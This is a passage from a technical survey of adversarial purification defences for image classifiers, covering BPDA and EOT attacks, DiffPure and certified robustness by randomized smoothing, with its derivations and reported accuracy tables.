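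Their remedy for a missing gradient was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but on the way back replaces it with a simpler function that has a usable derivative. If the purifier's output stays close to its input, the identity will do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In other words, the attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one.

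A purifier that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth turns 0.43 into 0.4. Changing the pixel slightly doesn't affect the output, so the true gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 0.4 instead. If that gradient is positive, the attacker raises the pixel from 0.43 to 0.46, a permitted change of 0.03, and the purifier rounds it to 0.5. The classifier's input therefore changes by 0.1, more than three times the attacker's change.

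The forward pass has to use the real purifier. If the identity replaced the purifier in both the forward and backward passes, the attacker would be attacking the classifier alone, which Athalye and colleagues found useless against one of the purifiers they tested.

For random defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ before the classifier, then

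$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Suppose a defence chooses among three transformations with equal probability, and the gradient of the loss for one pixel is +5 under one of them and −1 under each of the other two. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so an attacker who computes each step from a single run of the defence lowers the pixel two times out of three. But the average gradient is +1, so raising the pixel increases the expected loss.

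Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet picture. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizings and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more resizings as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new resizings throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to zero at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

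### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are mostly improbable images. Their defence, PixelDefend, uses a generative model that estimates an image's probability by predicting its pixels one after another. It searches close to the input for a more probable image and passes that to the classifier. They claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, using a classifier with only ordinary training. They ruled out an attack on the purifier and classifier together because the search is so long that its gradient vanishes, and because the attack would take too much computation.

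BPDA works without that gradient. PixelDefend can only return an image within a small distance of its input, so the identity function approximates PixelDefend well, and the attack cut accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, goes further and discards the input altogether. It relies on a generator $G$, a network trained to turn random vectors $z$ into realistic images, and it classifies the closest image that the generator can produce:

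$$f\big(G(z^*)\big), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|$$

When Samangouei and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN by differentiating through its search, they fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of handwritten digits, even with no limit on how much they could change the image. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was flawed, because an attacker with no limit can replace the digit with a different one and should succeed every time.

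They tested the idea behind Defense-GAN separately from its implementation by searching the generator's own images for ones that were close to the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. They always found one, so a realistic image can still fool the classifier. The change needed was on average only 1.46 times as large as for the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image untouched. The real version searches imperfectly and returns a slightly different image, which happened to defeat this attack. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 55%. A more accurate search would have made Defense-GAN easier to break, so its remaining robustness gives little support to the theory behind it.

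### A denoiser trained through a fixed classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a purifier using the classifier it was meant to protect. They first trained an ordinary denoiser to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. On ImageNet pictures with changes of up to 16/255, it removed more than 60% of the average pixel error, but accuracy under attack fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. They measured the error at each layer and found that the classifier amplified what remained until, near the output, it was almost as large as without denoising.

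They therefore moved the comparison from the pixels to the classifier's own activations:

$$L = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised version of its adversarial example, and $f_l$ gives the activations at layer $l$ of the fixed classifier. One version of the denoiser used the last convolutional layer, and a second used the logits, the class scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. A third replaced this comparison with the classifier's ordinary loss on the true label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest that Liao and colleagues won against 106 other teams, explains that training this third version changes the denoiser's parameters but keeps the guiding classifier's fixed. AToP later also trained the purifier while keeping the classifier fixed.

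The table gives the accuracies Liao and colleagues reported for attacks computed on known classifiers. Their main baseline, ensemble adversarial training, trains a classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models.

| Defence | Clean | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% |
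| denoiser, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| denoiser, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| denoiser, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The guided denoisers appeared to make classifiers highly robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They also seemed to generalise. A denoiser guided by one classifier protected a second almost as well as a denoiser trained for that second classifier, and a denoiser trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes still worked on the other 250.

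Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, and they could make the system output any class they chose. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because the denoiser is a differentiable network with no randomness. The original results looked good only because every attack ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks are usually called oblivious. Athalye and Carlini reply that surviving an oblivious attack means very little, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

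The training data had the same gap, because it included no examples designed to defeat the denoiser. Liao and colleagues prepared 210,000 attacked images in advance, using FGSM and an iterative version of it on undefended classifiers. These attacks were designed to maximise $L(f(x+\delta), y)$, whereas someone attacking the finished system would maximise $L(f(g(x+\delta)), y)$.

Another of their findings suggests why the denoiser was so easy to exploit. Its output differed more from the original picture than the attacked image did. It removed part of the attacker's change, but it also added small patterns of its own that pushed the classifier strongly towards the right answer. An attacker who could control those patterns could use them to push the classifier towards a wrong answer instead.

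### ME-Net and the attack used in training

The obvious fix is to train on attacks that go through the preprocessing step, and two early defences did so. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradients can't pass through this step, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for it and used it in adversarial training. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031.

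Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced the accuracy of the model with the encoding to 67%. A transferred attack should not beat a direct one, so the direct attack had to be weak. BPDA, using a smooth version of the encoding to compute gradients, reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding had made the model less robust because the model had only learned to resist the weak attack.

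Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) knew of this failure and expected their method, *ME-Net*, to avoid it. ME-Net deletes random pixels, which is meant to destroy the attacker's pattern, and then reconstructs the image by matrix estimation. Matrix estimation recovers a table of numbers from a sample of its entries, provided the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few patterns. Most CIFAR-10 images are close to low rank, since fewer than five components capture 90% of an image's energy. The classifier trains on the reconstructed images. Each random mask gives a different reconstruction of the same image, and Yang and colleagues hoped that these would also supply some of the extra data that robust training needs.

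The combined version used seven steps of PGD with BPDA to produce its training examples. Yang and colleagues reported 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 85.5% against 79.4%. A larger network reached 55.1% robust accuracy.

Their tests against BPDA ran for 1,000 steps, but they did not average over the random masks. They also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, and both did worse than plain BPDA. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took this as evidence that neither was the right adaptive attack. They first repeated the BPDA test on models that used a fast form of matrix estimation, with similar results to the original paper. Then they averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step:

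| Attack | ME-Net, ordinary training | ME-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT | 15% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gave the same network more than 40%, so ME-Net had again reduced robustness. Tramèr and colleagues think the training attack was probably too weak. It drew a new mask at every step but never averaged over masks, so it rarely came close to the worst case. They found this pattern in several of the 13 defences they studied, and their general recommendations include using a strong adaptive attack during training.

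The higher clean accuracy then looks less impressive too, because a model that has learned to resist only weak attacks gives up less accuracy on clean images, as in the trade-off Tsipras and colleagues measured.

Tramèr and colleagues did not re-test the model behind the 52.8% result, because it used a slower form of matrix estimation and adversarial training with that form takes around ten years of processor time. They did test the slower form with ordinary training, and the same attack reduced its accuracy to 13%, so the choice of reconstruction method probably would not have made the defence robust.

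One finding did favour training on purified inputs. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier directly, they couldn't push its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary classifier's accuracy drops to zero. Training on masked and reconstructed images had made the classifier itself slightly robust, although it had never trained on adversarial examples.

### Denoised smoothing: training on random noise

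In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) also trained a denoiser through a fixed classifier, but without an attack. The finished system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, denoises and classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. This voting procedure, called randomized smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain $\ell_2$ size can alter the answer. The guarantee is only useful if the classifier is accurate on noisy images. Ordinary classifiers are not, so the denoiser has to remove random noise rather than an attacker's pattern.

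Salman and colleagues compared two training objectives, with $\delta$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\delta) - x\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}\;\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(D(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big)$$

$L_{\text{MSE}}$ measures how far the output of a denoiser $D$ is from the original pixels. $L_{\text{Stab}}$ is the cross-entropy loss $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ between the classifier's class probabilities $F$ for the denoised image and the class $f(x)$ it predicts for the clean image. $L_{\text{Stab}}$ needs no human labels, and its gradient passes through the frozen classifier to the denoiser. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser trained on $L_{\text{Stab}}$ from the start gave the best results, consistent with Liao and colleagues' earlier finding about pixel losses.

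The share of CIFAR-10 images that the system provably classified correctly under any $\ell_2$ change of up to 0.25 rose from 7% without a denoiser to 56% with one. Retraining the whole classifier on noisy images gave 59%, only 3 points more than keeping it frozen and adding the denoiser. The gap was 19 points on ImageNet at a limit of 0.5, with 33% for the denoiser and 52% for retraining. Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers on substitute classifiers, for cases where the defender can't see inside the real one. These denoisers gave 45% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.25.

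A better attack can't lower these percentages, whereas it could lower those claimed for the guided denoiser or ME-Net. The training adds random noise and doesn't search for a worst case, so a weak search can't undermine it. However, the guarantees cover only small changes. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, the certified share on CIFAR-10 was 19%.

### Test-time defences re-tested in 2022

By 2022, many new purifiers ran an optimisation on each image when classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine such defences and compared each with its underlying classifier. Seven of them altered the image. The table shows the robust accuracy of these seven on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their running time as a multiple of the classifier's.

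| What the purifier does to the image | Classifier alone | With purifier, reported | With purifier, re-tested | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowers a detector's estimate that it is adversarial | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% | 40× |
| raises the classifier's loss for all classes at once | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 46× |
| makes altered copies look alike to an extra network | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 407× |
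| raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |
| makes the classifier agree on two altered copies | 0.0% | 51.0% | 3.7% | 518× |
| takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 7.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 4× |
| adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 0.0% | 69.7% | 33.7% | 176× |

None of the four purifiers attached to an already robust classifier improved it, and three made it worse. One of the two defences that adapt the classifier instead of the image also weakened a robust model, from 53.9% to 52.2%.

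The purifier that raises the loss for all classes shows how extra processing can do harm. It can move each pixel by up to 8/255 on top of the attacker's 8/255, so the classifier can receive an image up to 16/255 away from the original, twice the distance it was trained for. The attacker also influences the direction of both moves.

The original tests had failed in different ways. The detector-based purifier seemed to help when the attack was computed on the classifier alone, raising accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0%, but a direct attack with BPDA reduced accuracy to 43.8%. The purifier that raises confidence can change only how certain the classifier appears, not its decision. This flattens the loss and interferes with any attack that relies on gradients or scores. An attack that uses only the predicted class reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the purifier.

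Some evaluations also misused AutoAttack. By default, it returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier, so if the classifier is already robust, most of the "attacked" images that a tester then passes to the purifier are clean. For the purifier that compares altered copies, this made AutoAttack look weaker than simpler attacks.

Yoon and colleagues built the purifier in the last row, which is the closest of the nine to the later diffusion purifiers because it uses noise. The strongest attack in their evaluation combined EOT with BPDA and treated the whole cleaning process as the identity. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the process consists of ordinary network passes, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient. They averaged this gradient over 200 runs and more than halved the reported accuracy. BPDA had exposed PixelDefend's weakness, but here it led to an overestimate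 of robustness. The remaining 33.7% is still a substantial gain for a classifier that had no robustness of its own, but it is well below what adversarial training had achieved by then.

### What this means for combined methods

Changing which weights are updated does not make up for a weak training attack. Training both the purifier and the classifier, as Ryu and Choi did in 2022, lets the two models adapt to each other, but the defender can no longer keep an existing classifier unchanged. Joint training still depends on adversarial examples that come close to the worst case for the complete system, as did ME-Net, which trained its classifier, and the guided denoiser, which kept its classifier frozen.

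*AMRM-Pure* (2026) applies this lesson in a variant of its purifier. It generates adversarial examples against the purifier and classifier together, then fine-tunes the purifier on them. Generating the whole set beforehand takes less computation than attacking the updated model for each batch, but the examples then target the purifier as it was before fine-tuning. Mądry and colleagues recomputed their examples throughout training because a model's worst-case inputs change as it learns.

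The computation needed for adversarial training pushes defenders towards weak attacks. Seven PGD steps with one random mask each require seven purifications per training image. Averaging over 40 masks at each step, as Tramèr and colleagues did in their test, would require 280, and the whole procedure repeats in every pass through the data. An attacker needs to do this computation only for the images they want to alter. Training against the attack that a purifier will eventually face gets harder as the purifier becomes slower and more random.

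A fair test of a combined method must compare it with both the classifier without the purifier and adversarial training alone, using the same network design for all three. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net both beat adversarial training in their original evaluations but fell behind it once the attack properly accounted for the preprocessing.

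## 2020-2023: cleaning images with diffusion models, and what added noise can guarantee

The noise-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues kept some robustness even when Croce and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), develops the same idea with a stronger generative model. It combines an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without training either further. The paper reported higher robust accuracy than most adversarially trained networks of the time, and argued that the added noise removes the effect of the attacker's change. According to the theory of randomized smoothing, however, the changes that noise can provably neutralise are much smaller than those DiffPure was meant to withstand.

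### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model has two processes. The forward process mixes an image with more and more Gaussian noise until, at time $t=1$, almost nothing of the image remains. The reverse process uses a neural network to remove noise in small steps, and produces a new image if it starts from pure noise. DiffPure stops the forward process at an earlier time $t^*$, while most of the image remains, and then runs the reverse process from there.

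The noise can go in all at once. If $x_a$ is the attacked image, then

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\alpha(t)$ is the share of the image's variance that remains at time $t$. It falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at $t=1$. The formula shrinks the image slightly as it adds noise.

To go back, DiffPure needs the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The diffusion model's network $s_\theta(x,t)$ estimates it for every noise level, and DiffPure uses the estimate to solve

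$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

from $t^*$ back to 0. Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and $\bar{w}$ supplies fresh random noise. Time runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative. Each step therefore enlarges the image slightly, moves it along the score and adds a little new noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 steps. The classifier then labels the result. Because both the forward and the reverse process are random, two runs on the same image give different outputs.

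### What the two theorems prove

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. Nie and colleagues measure the difference between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical, and show that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x)\big\|^2 dx \;\le\; 0$$

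The integral averages a squared difference between the two scores, so it can't be negative. The divergence therefore keeps falling until the distributions coincide, whatever attack produced $q$.

The theorem doesn't establish how much noise is enough. It also applies to whole populations of images, as *LoRID* (2024) notes of its own version for discrete time steps. Two populations can become alike because noise has destroyed all the information in them. At $t=1$, clean and attacked images are both pure noise, so their distributions match, but the class is lost and the reverse process turns either into a realistic picture of something else.

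A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$. Write $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for the variance of the noise relative to the unshrunk image. If the score is bounded, then with high probability

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sigma C + \gamma C_s$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $C$ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability, $C_s$ is twice the bound on the score, and $\gamma$ is half the total noise rate up to $t^*$. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is Nie and colleagues' argument for keeping it small.

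For a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$ and a probability of 95%, the first two terms alone allow a typical error of about 71 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, which is far too large to guarantee that the image keeps its class. The bound is also smallest at $t^*=0$, when there is no purification and the attack remains in full. *ADBM* (2024), which describes a later diffusion purifier, proves that its method would remove the attack completely if its training loss reached zero, and finds no comparably strong guarantee for DiffPure.

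### A worked example on CIFAR-10

The diffusion model that Nie and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). Its noise rate rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, and it represents pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, as *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) records. Adding up the rate gives

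$$\alpha(t) = \exp(-0.1t - 9.95t^2)$$

At $t^* = 0.1$, or 100 of 1,000 steps, $\alpha$ is 0.896, so about 90% of the image's variance remains. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.896} = 0.322$. An 8/255 change is 0.063 on the model's scale, which is twice as wide as the usual one, and the forward formula shrinks it to 0.059. The attacker's change to any single pixel value is therefore a little under a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

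But the attacker changes 3,072 values in a coordinated way, while the noise is independent from one value to the next. If every value moves by the full 0.059, the change has length $0.059 \times \sqrt{3072} = 3.29$. Along the direction of the attack, the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.322. The clean and attacked versions of the image are therefore about ten noise standard deviations apart.

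Someone who knew both versions and received a noised copy of one could tell which it was, with about one error in six million. The KL divergence between the two noised distributions is 52, which is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. *CLIPure* (2025) uses the same formula. The divergence was infinite before noise was added, so it has fallen, as the theorem requires, but it is still far from zero.

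Repeating the calculation for other stopping times shows how much noise it would take to hide the attack. Noise levels are relative to the unshrunk image, on the 0–255 scale.

| Stopping time $t^*$ | Image variance left | Noise per pixel value | Distance between clean and attacked versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 22 | 20 standard deviations |
| 0.10 | 90% | 43 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 79% | 66 | 6.7 |
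| 0.30 | 40% | 157 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 8% | 435 | 1.0 |

At $t^*=0.5$ the noise is much larger than the difference between black and white, and little of the picture remains, but the best possible guess about which version lies under the noise is still right about 70% of the time. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) denoised CIFAR-10 images containing noise of standard deviation 255, a level between the last two rows of the table. Even without an attack, a strong classifier then recognised only 49.5% of the images.

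So no stopping time $t^*$ both hides an 8/255 change and leaves the picture recognisable. A larger $t^*$ removes more of the attack but preserves the class less reliably. When Nie and colleagues raised $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while robust accuracy under an attack using BPDA and EOT rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. Beyond a certain point robust accuracy falls too, because the purifier itself starts to change the class. In 2026, *NADD* still describes this trade-off as a limit on purification against stronger attacks.

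The calculation doesn't prove that DiffPure fails. The purifier has neither version of the image to compare against, and a trace that a perfect test could detect doesn't necessarily change the classifier's output. Whether it does depends on both the purifier and the classifier, so only an attack on the whole system can show whether it does.

Larger pictures tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. On face photographs from the CelebA-HQ dataset, Nie and colleagues could set $t^*$ to 0.5. A classifier that checks for glasses then had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 90.6% under BPDA with EOT at 16/255. For smiles, which depend on finer detail, the figures were 87.6% and 59.1%.

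### DiffPure's original results

The table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained network in Nie and colleagues' comparison that had the same or a closely related design and used no outside data. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack, except that the figures for the adversarially trained DeiT-S come from its original paper.

| Dataset and attack limit | Classifier | DiffPure, clean / robust | Adversarial training, clean / robust |
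|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% / 70.6% | 87.5% / 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.0% / 78.6% | 91.8% / 78.3% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% / 40.9% | 64.0% / 37.9% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6% / 43.2% | 66.5% / 35.5% |

Against unseen attacks, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 reached 70.0% accuracy for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, 70.9% for $\ell_2$ changes of 1 and 55.0% for the spatial attack StAdv. It therefore seemed to beat each of Laidlaw and colleagues' adversarially trained networks on the attack that network was trained against, although by only a point on StAdv.

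Nie and colleagues also placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and the combination was more robust than either defence alone. PixelDefend had added no robustness when used the same way.

They took more care over the attack than most earlier work on purification. Ordinary backpropagation stores every step of the reverse process, so memory grows with the number of steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient in a fixed amount of memory by solving a second equation alongside the reverse process. In a one-dimensional example with a known answer, the method's error shrank as the steps got smaller. They averaged gradients over 20 runs and reported the lower result from two versions of AutoAttack.

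DiffPure's measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone left accuracy at 89.6%, no lower than on clean images. BPDA with EOT lowered it to 81.4%, and AutoAttack with adjoint gradients to 70.6%. Each figure comes from only 512 test images, so sampling error alone is about four points either way. However, the adversarially trained networks mostly scored within 1.5 points of their results on the full test set. Later, stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy much further.

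DiffPure was also slow. At $t^*=0.1$, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds on a V100 graphics processor, 190 times as long as without purification.

### Randomized smoothing: what noise can prove

Randomized smoothing, which Salman and colleagues combined with a denoiser, classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. This use of noise allows a proof of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* exactly how large a change to the input the vote can withstand.

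Suppose the underlying classifier gives class $A$ to noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p_A$, and the runner-up class with probability at most $p_B$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the vote. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$ means that a normal variable stays below 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time. If nothing is known about the runner-up, $p_B$ can be as high as $1-p_A$, and the formula becomes

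$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The proof starts from the fact that an attacker can only move the centre of the noise cloud. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the cloud by $\delta$ without changing its shape. The worst classifier would be one whose correct answers lie as far as possible from where the cloud is going. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It gives class $A$ with probability $p_A$ before the shift, so the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the centre. The shift moves the centre $\|\delta\|$ closer, and the probability of class $A$ becomes

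$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half, so class $A$ keeps its majority, as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ on the usual 0–1 pixel scale, a classifier that is right on 90% of noisy copies has a radius of 0.32, and one that is right on 99% has a radius of 0.58.

The theorem allows the underlying classifier to be random, so it also covers a vote over many DiffPure runs. The ratio $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ is the length of the change in noise standard deviations, as in the CIFAR-10 example. At $t^*=0.1$, an 8/255 change can be 10.2 standard deviations long. To guarantee that the vote stays correct under a change that large, DiffPure would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in about $10^{24}$.

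Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. A real network may withstand larger changes, but proving that would require more information about the network.

### Carlini and colleagues' certified results

Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifiers on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues avoided this by using a diffusion model as the denoiser, in the design that Salman and colleagues had introduced. The only adjustment is to find the time $t$ at which the diffusion model expects the right amount of noise, by solving

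$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The defence scales the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and the diffusion model estimates the clean image in a single pass. An off-the-shelf classifier then labels the estimate. The defence repeats this process 100,000 times and takes a vote over the labels. On DiffPure's schedule, $\sigma = 0.25$ would correspond to $t = 0.145$, so the two defences use similar amounts of noise.

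On ImageNet, they certified 71.1% of images against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method, with 82.8% clean accuracy. For changes of up to 3, they certified fewer images than networks trained specifically for smoothing. They suggest that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original and may belong to another class.

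On CIFAR-10 they also fine-tuned the classifier on noised and denoised training images. The table shows the share of test images that each system classifies correctly with a certificate for the given $\ell_2$ limit.

| System | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' denoiser | 72.0% | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion model, WideResNet | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
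| the same, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion model, vision transformer | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| the same, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The clean accuracies are for the noise level that works best at a limit of 0.25. Larger limits can require more noise, and at a limit of 1.0 the unmodified vision transformer's clean accuracy is 77.0%.

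As in ME-Net, the purifier stays fixed while the classifier is trained on its output. This helped the WideResNet most, adding 6 to 10 points. The vision transformer had already been trained on a much larger collection of photographs and was less affected by the traces of denoising. After fine-tuning, the WideResNet beat earlier smoothing methods without outside data at limits of 0.25 and 0.5, but not at 0.75 or 1.0.

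Clean accuracy also rose, by two to three points, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The training images contained random noise but no worst-case changes, so the classifier only had to adapt to the denoiser's output.

The diffusion model outperforms earlier denoisers partly because it was trained on many noise levels. With the vision transformer, accuracy on images with $\sigma=0.5$ noise was 60.1% using a denoiser trained at exactly that level and 72.3% using a diffusion model trained on the full range.

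Carlini and colleagues also found that the usual step-by-step reverse process made images harder to classify than a single pass. Each step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model replaces it with plausible but invented details. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the problem to errors that accumulate over the steps. But a multi-step method without fresh noise did better than a single pass. At $\sigma=1$, it raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%.

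Nie and colleagues had found the opposite under attack. Replacing DiffPure's random reverse process with a deterministic one raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 90.8% but cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. They attributed the drop to the loss of randomness and cited smoothing theory. But the smoothing guarantee comes from the noise added to the input, which both versions of DiffPure add, so the theory doesn't explain why further noise during the reverse process should raise robust accuracy by about 31 points. The further noise may make the defence more robust, or it may mostly make the attacker's gradients unreliable, as randomness did in several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

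### Why the certificates stop short of 8/255

The certificates cover changes up to a certain $\ell_2$ length, whereas the most common test on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Changes within that limit can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, so a certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover them all.

With $\sigma=0.25$ it can't. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from random samples and accept a 0.1% risk of error. In the best case, all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. The lower bound is then $0.001^{1/100000} = 0.99993$, and the radius is

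$$0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99993) = 0.25 \times 3.81 = 0.95$$

This explains why all of Carlini and colleagues' systems with $\sigma=0.25$ certify 0% of images at a limit of 1.0. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains that dividing the radius by the square root of the number of pixel values gives a limit per pixel value. A radius of 0.95 therefore covers changes of up to 4.4/255 per pixel value. The fine-tuned vision transformer certifies 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, which covers changes of up to 2.3/255.

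Taking more samples hardly increases the radius that can be certified. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with $\sigma=0.25$ would take about four trillion noisy copies of each image, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label. At the 825 copies per second that Carlini and colleagues measured on an A100 processor, that would take about 150 years per image, compared with two minutes for the standard 100,000 copies.

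More noise extends the range. With $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 1.74 is possible if the classifier is right on 99.975% of noisy copies, and with $\sigma=1$ it needs to be right on only 96%. But the classifier can recognise few images that reliably under so much noise. None of the CIFAR-10 systems in the table certifies more than 36.4% of images at a limit of 1.0, and the share at 1.74 can only be lower. By then, adversarially trained networks had reached about 66% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, although this is only an upper bound on their true robustness.

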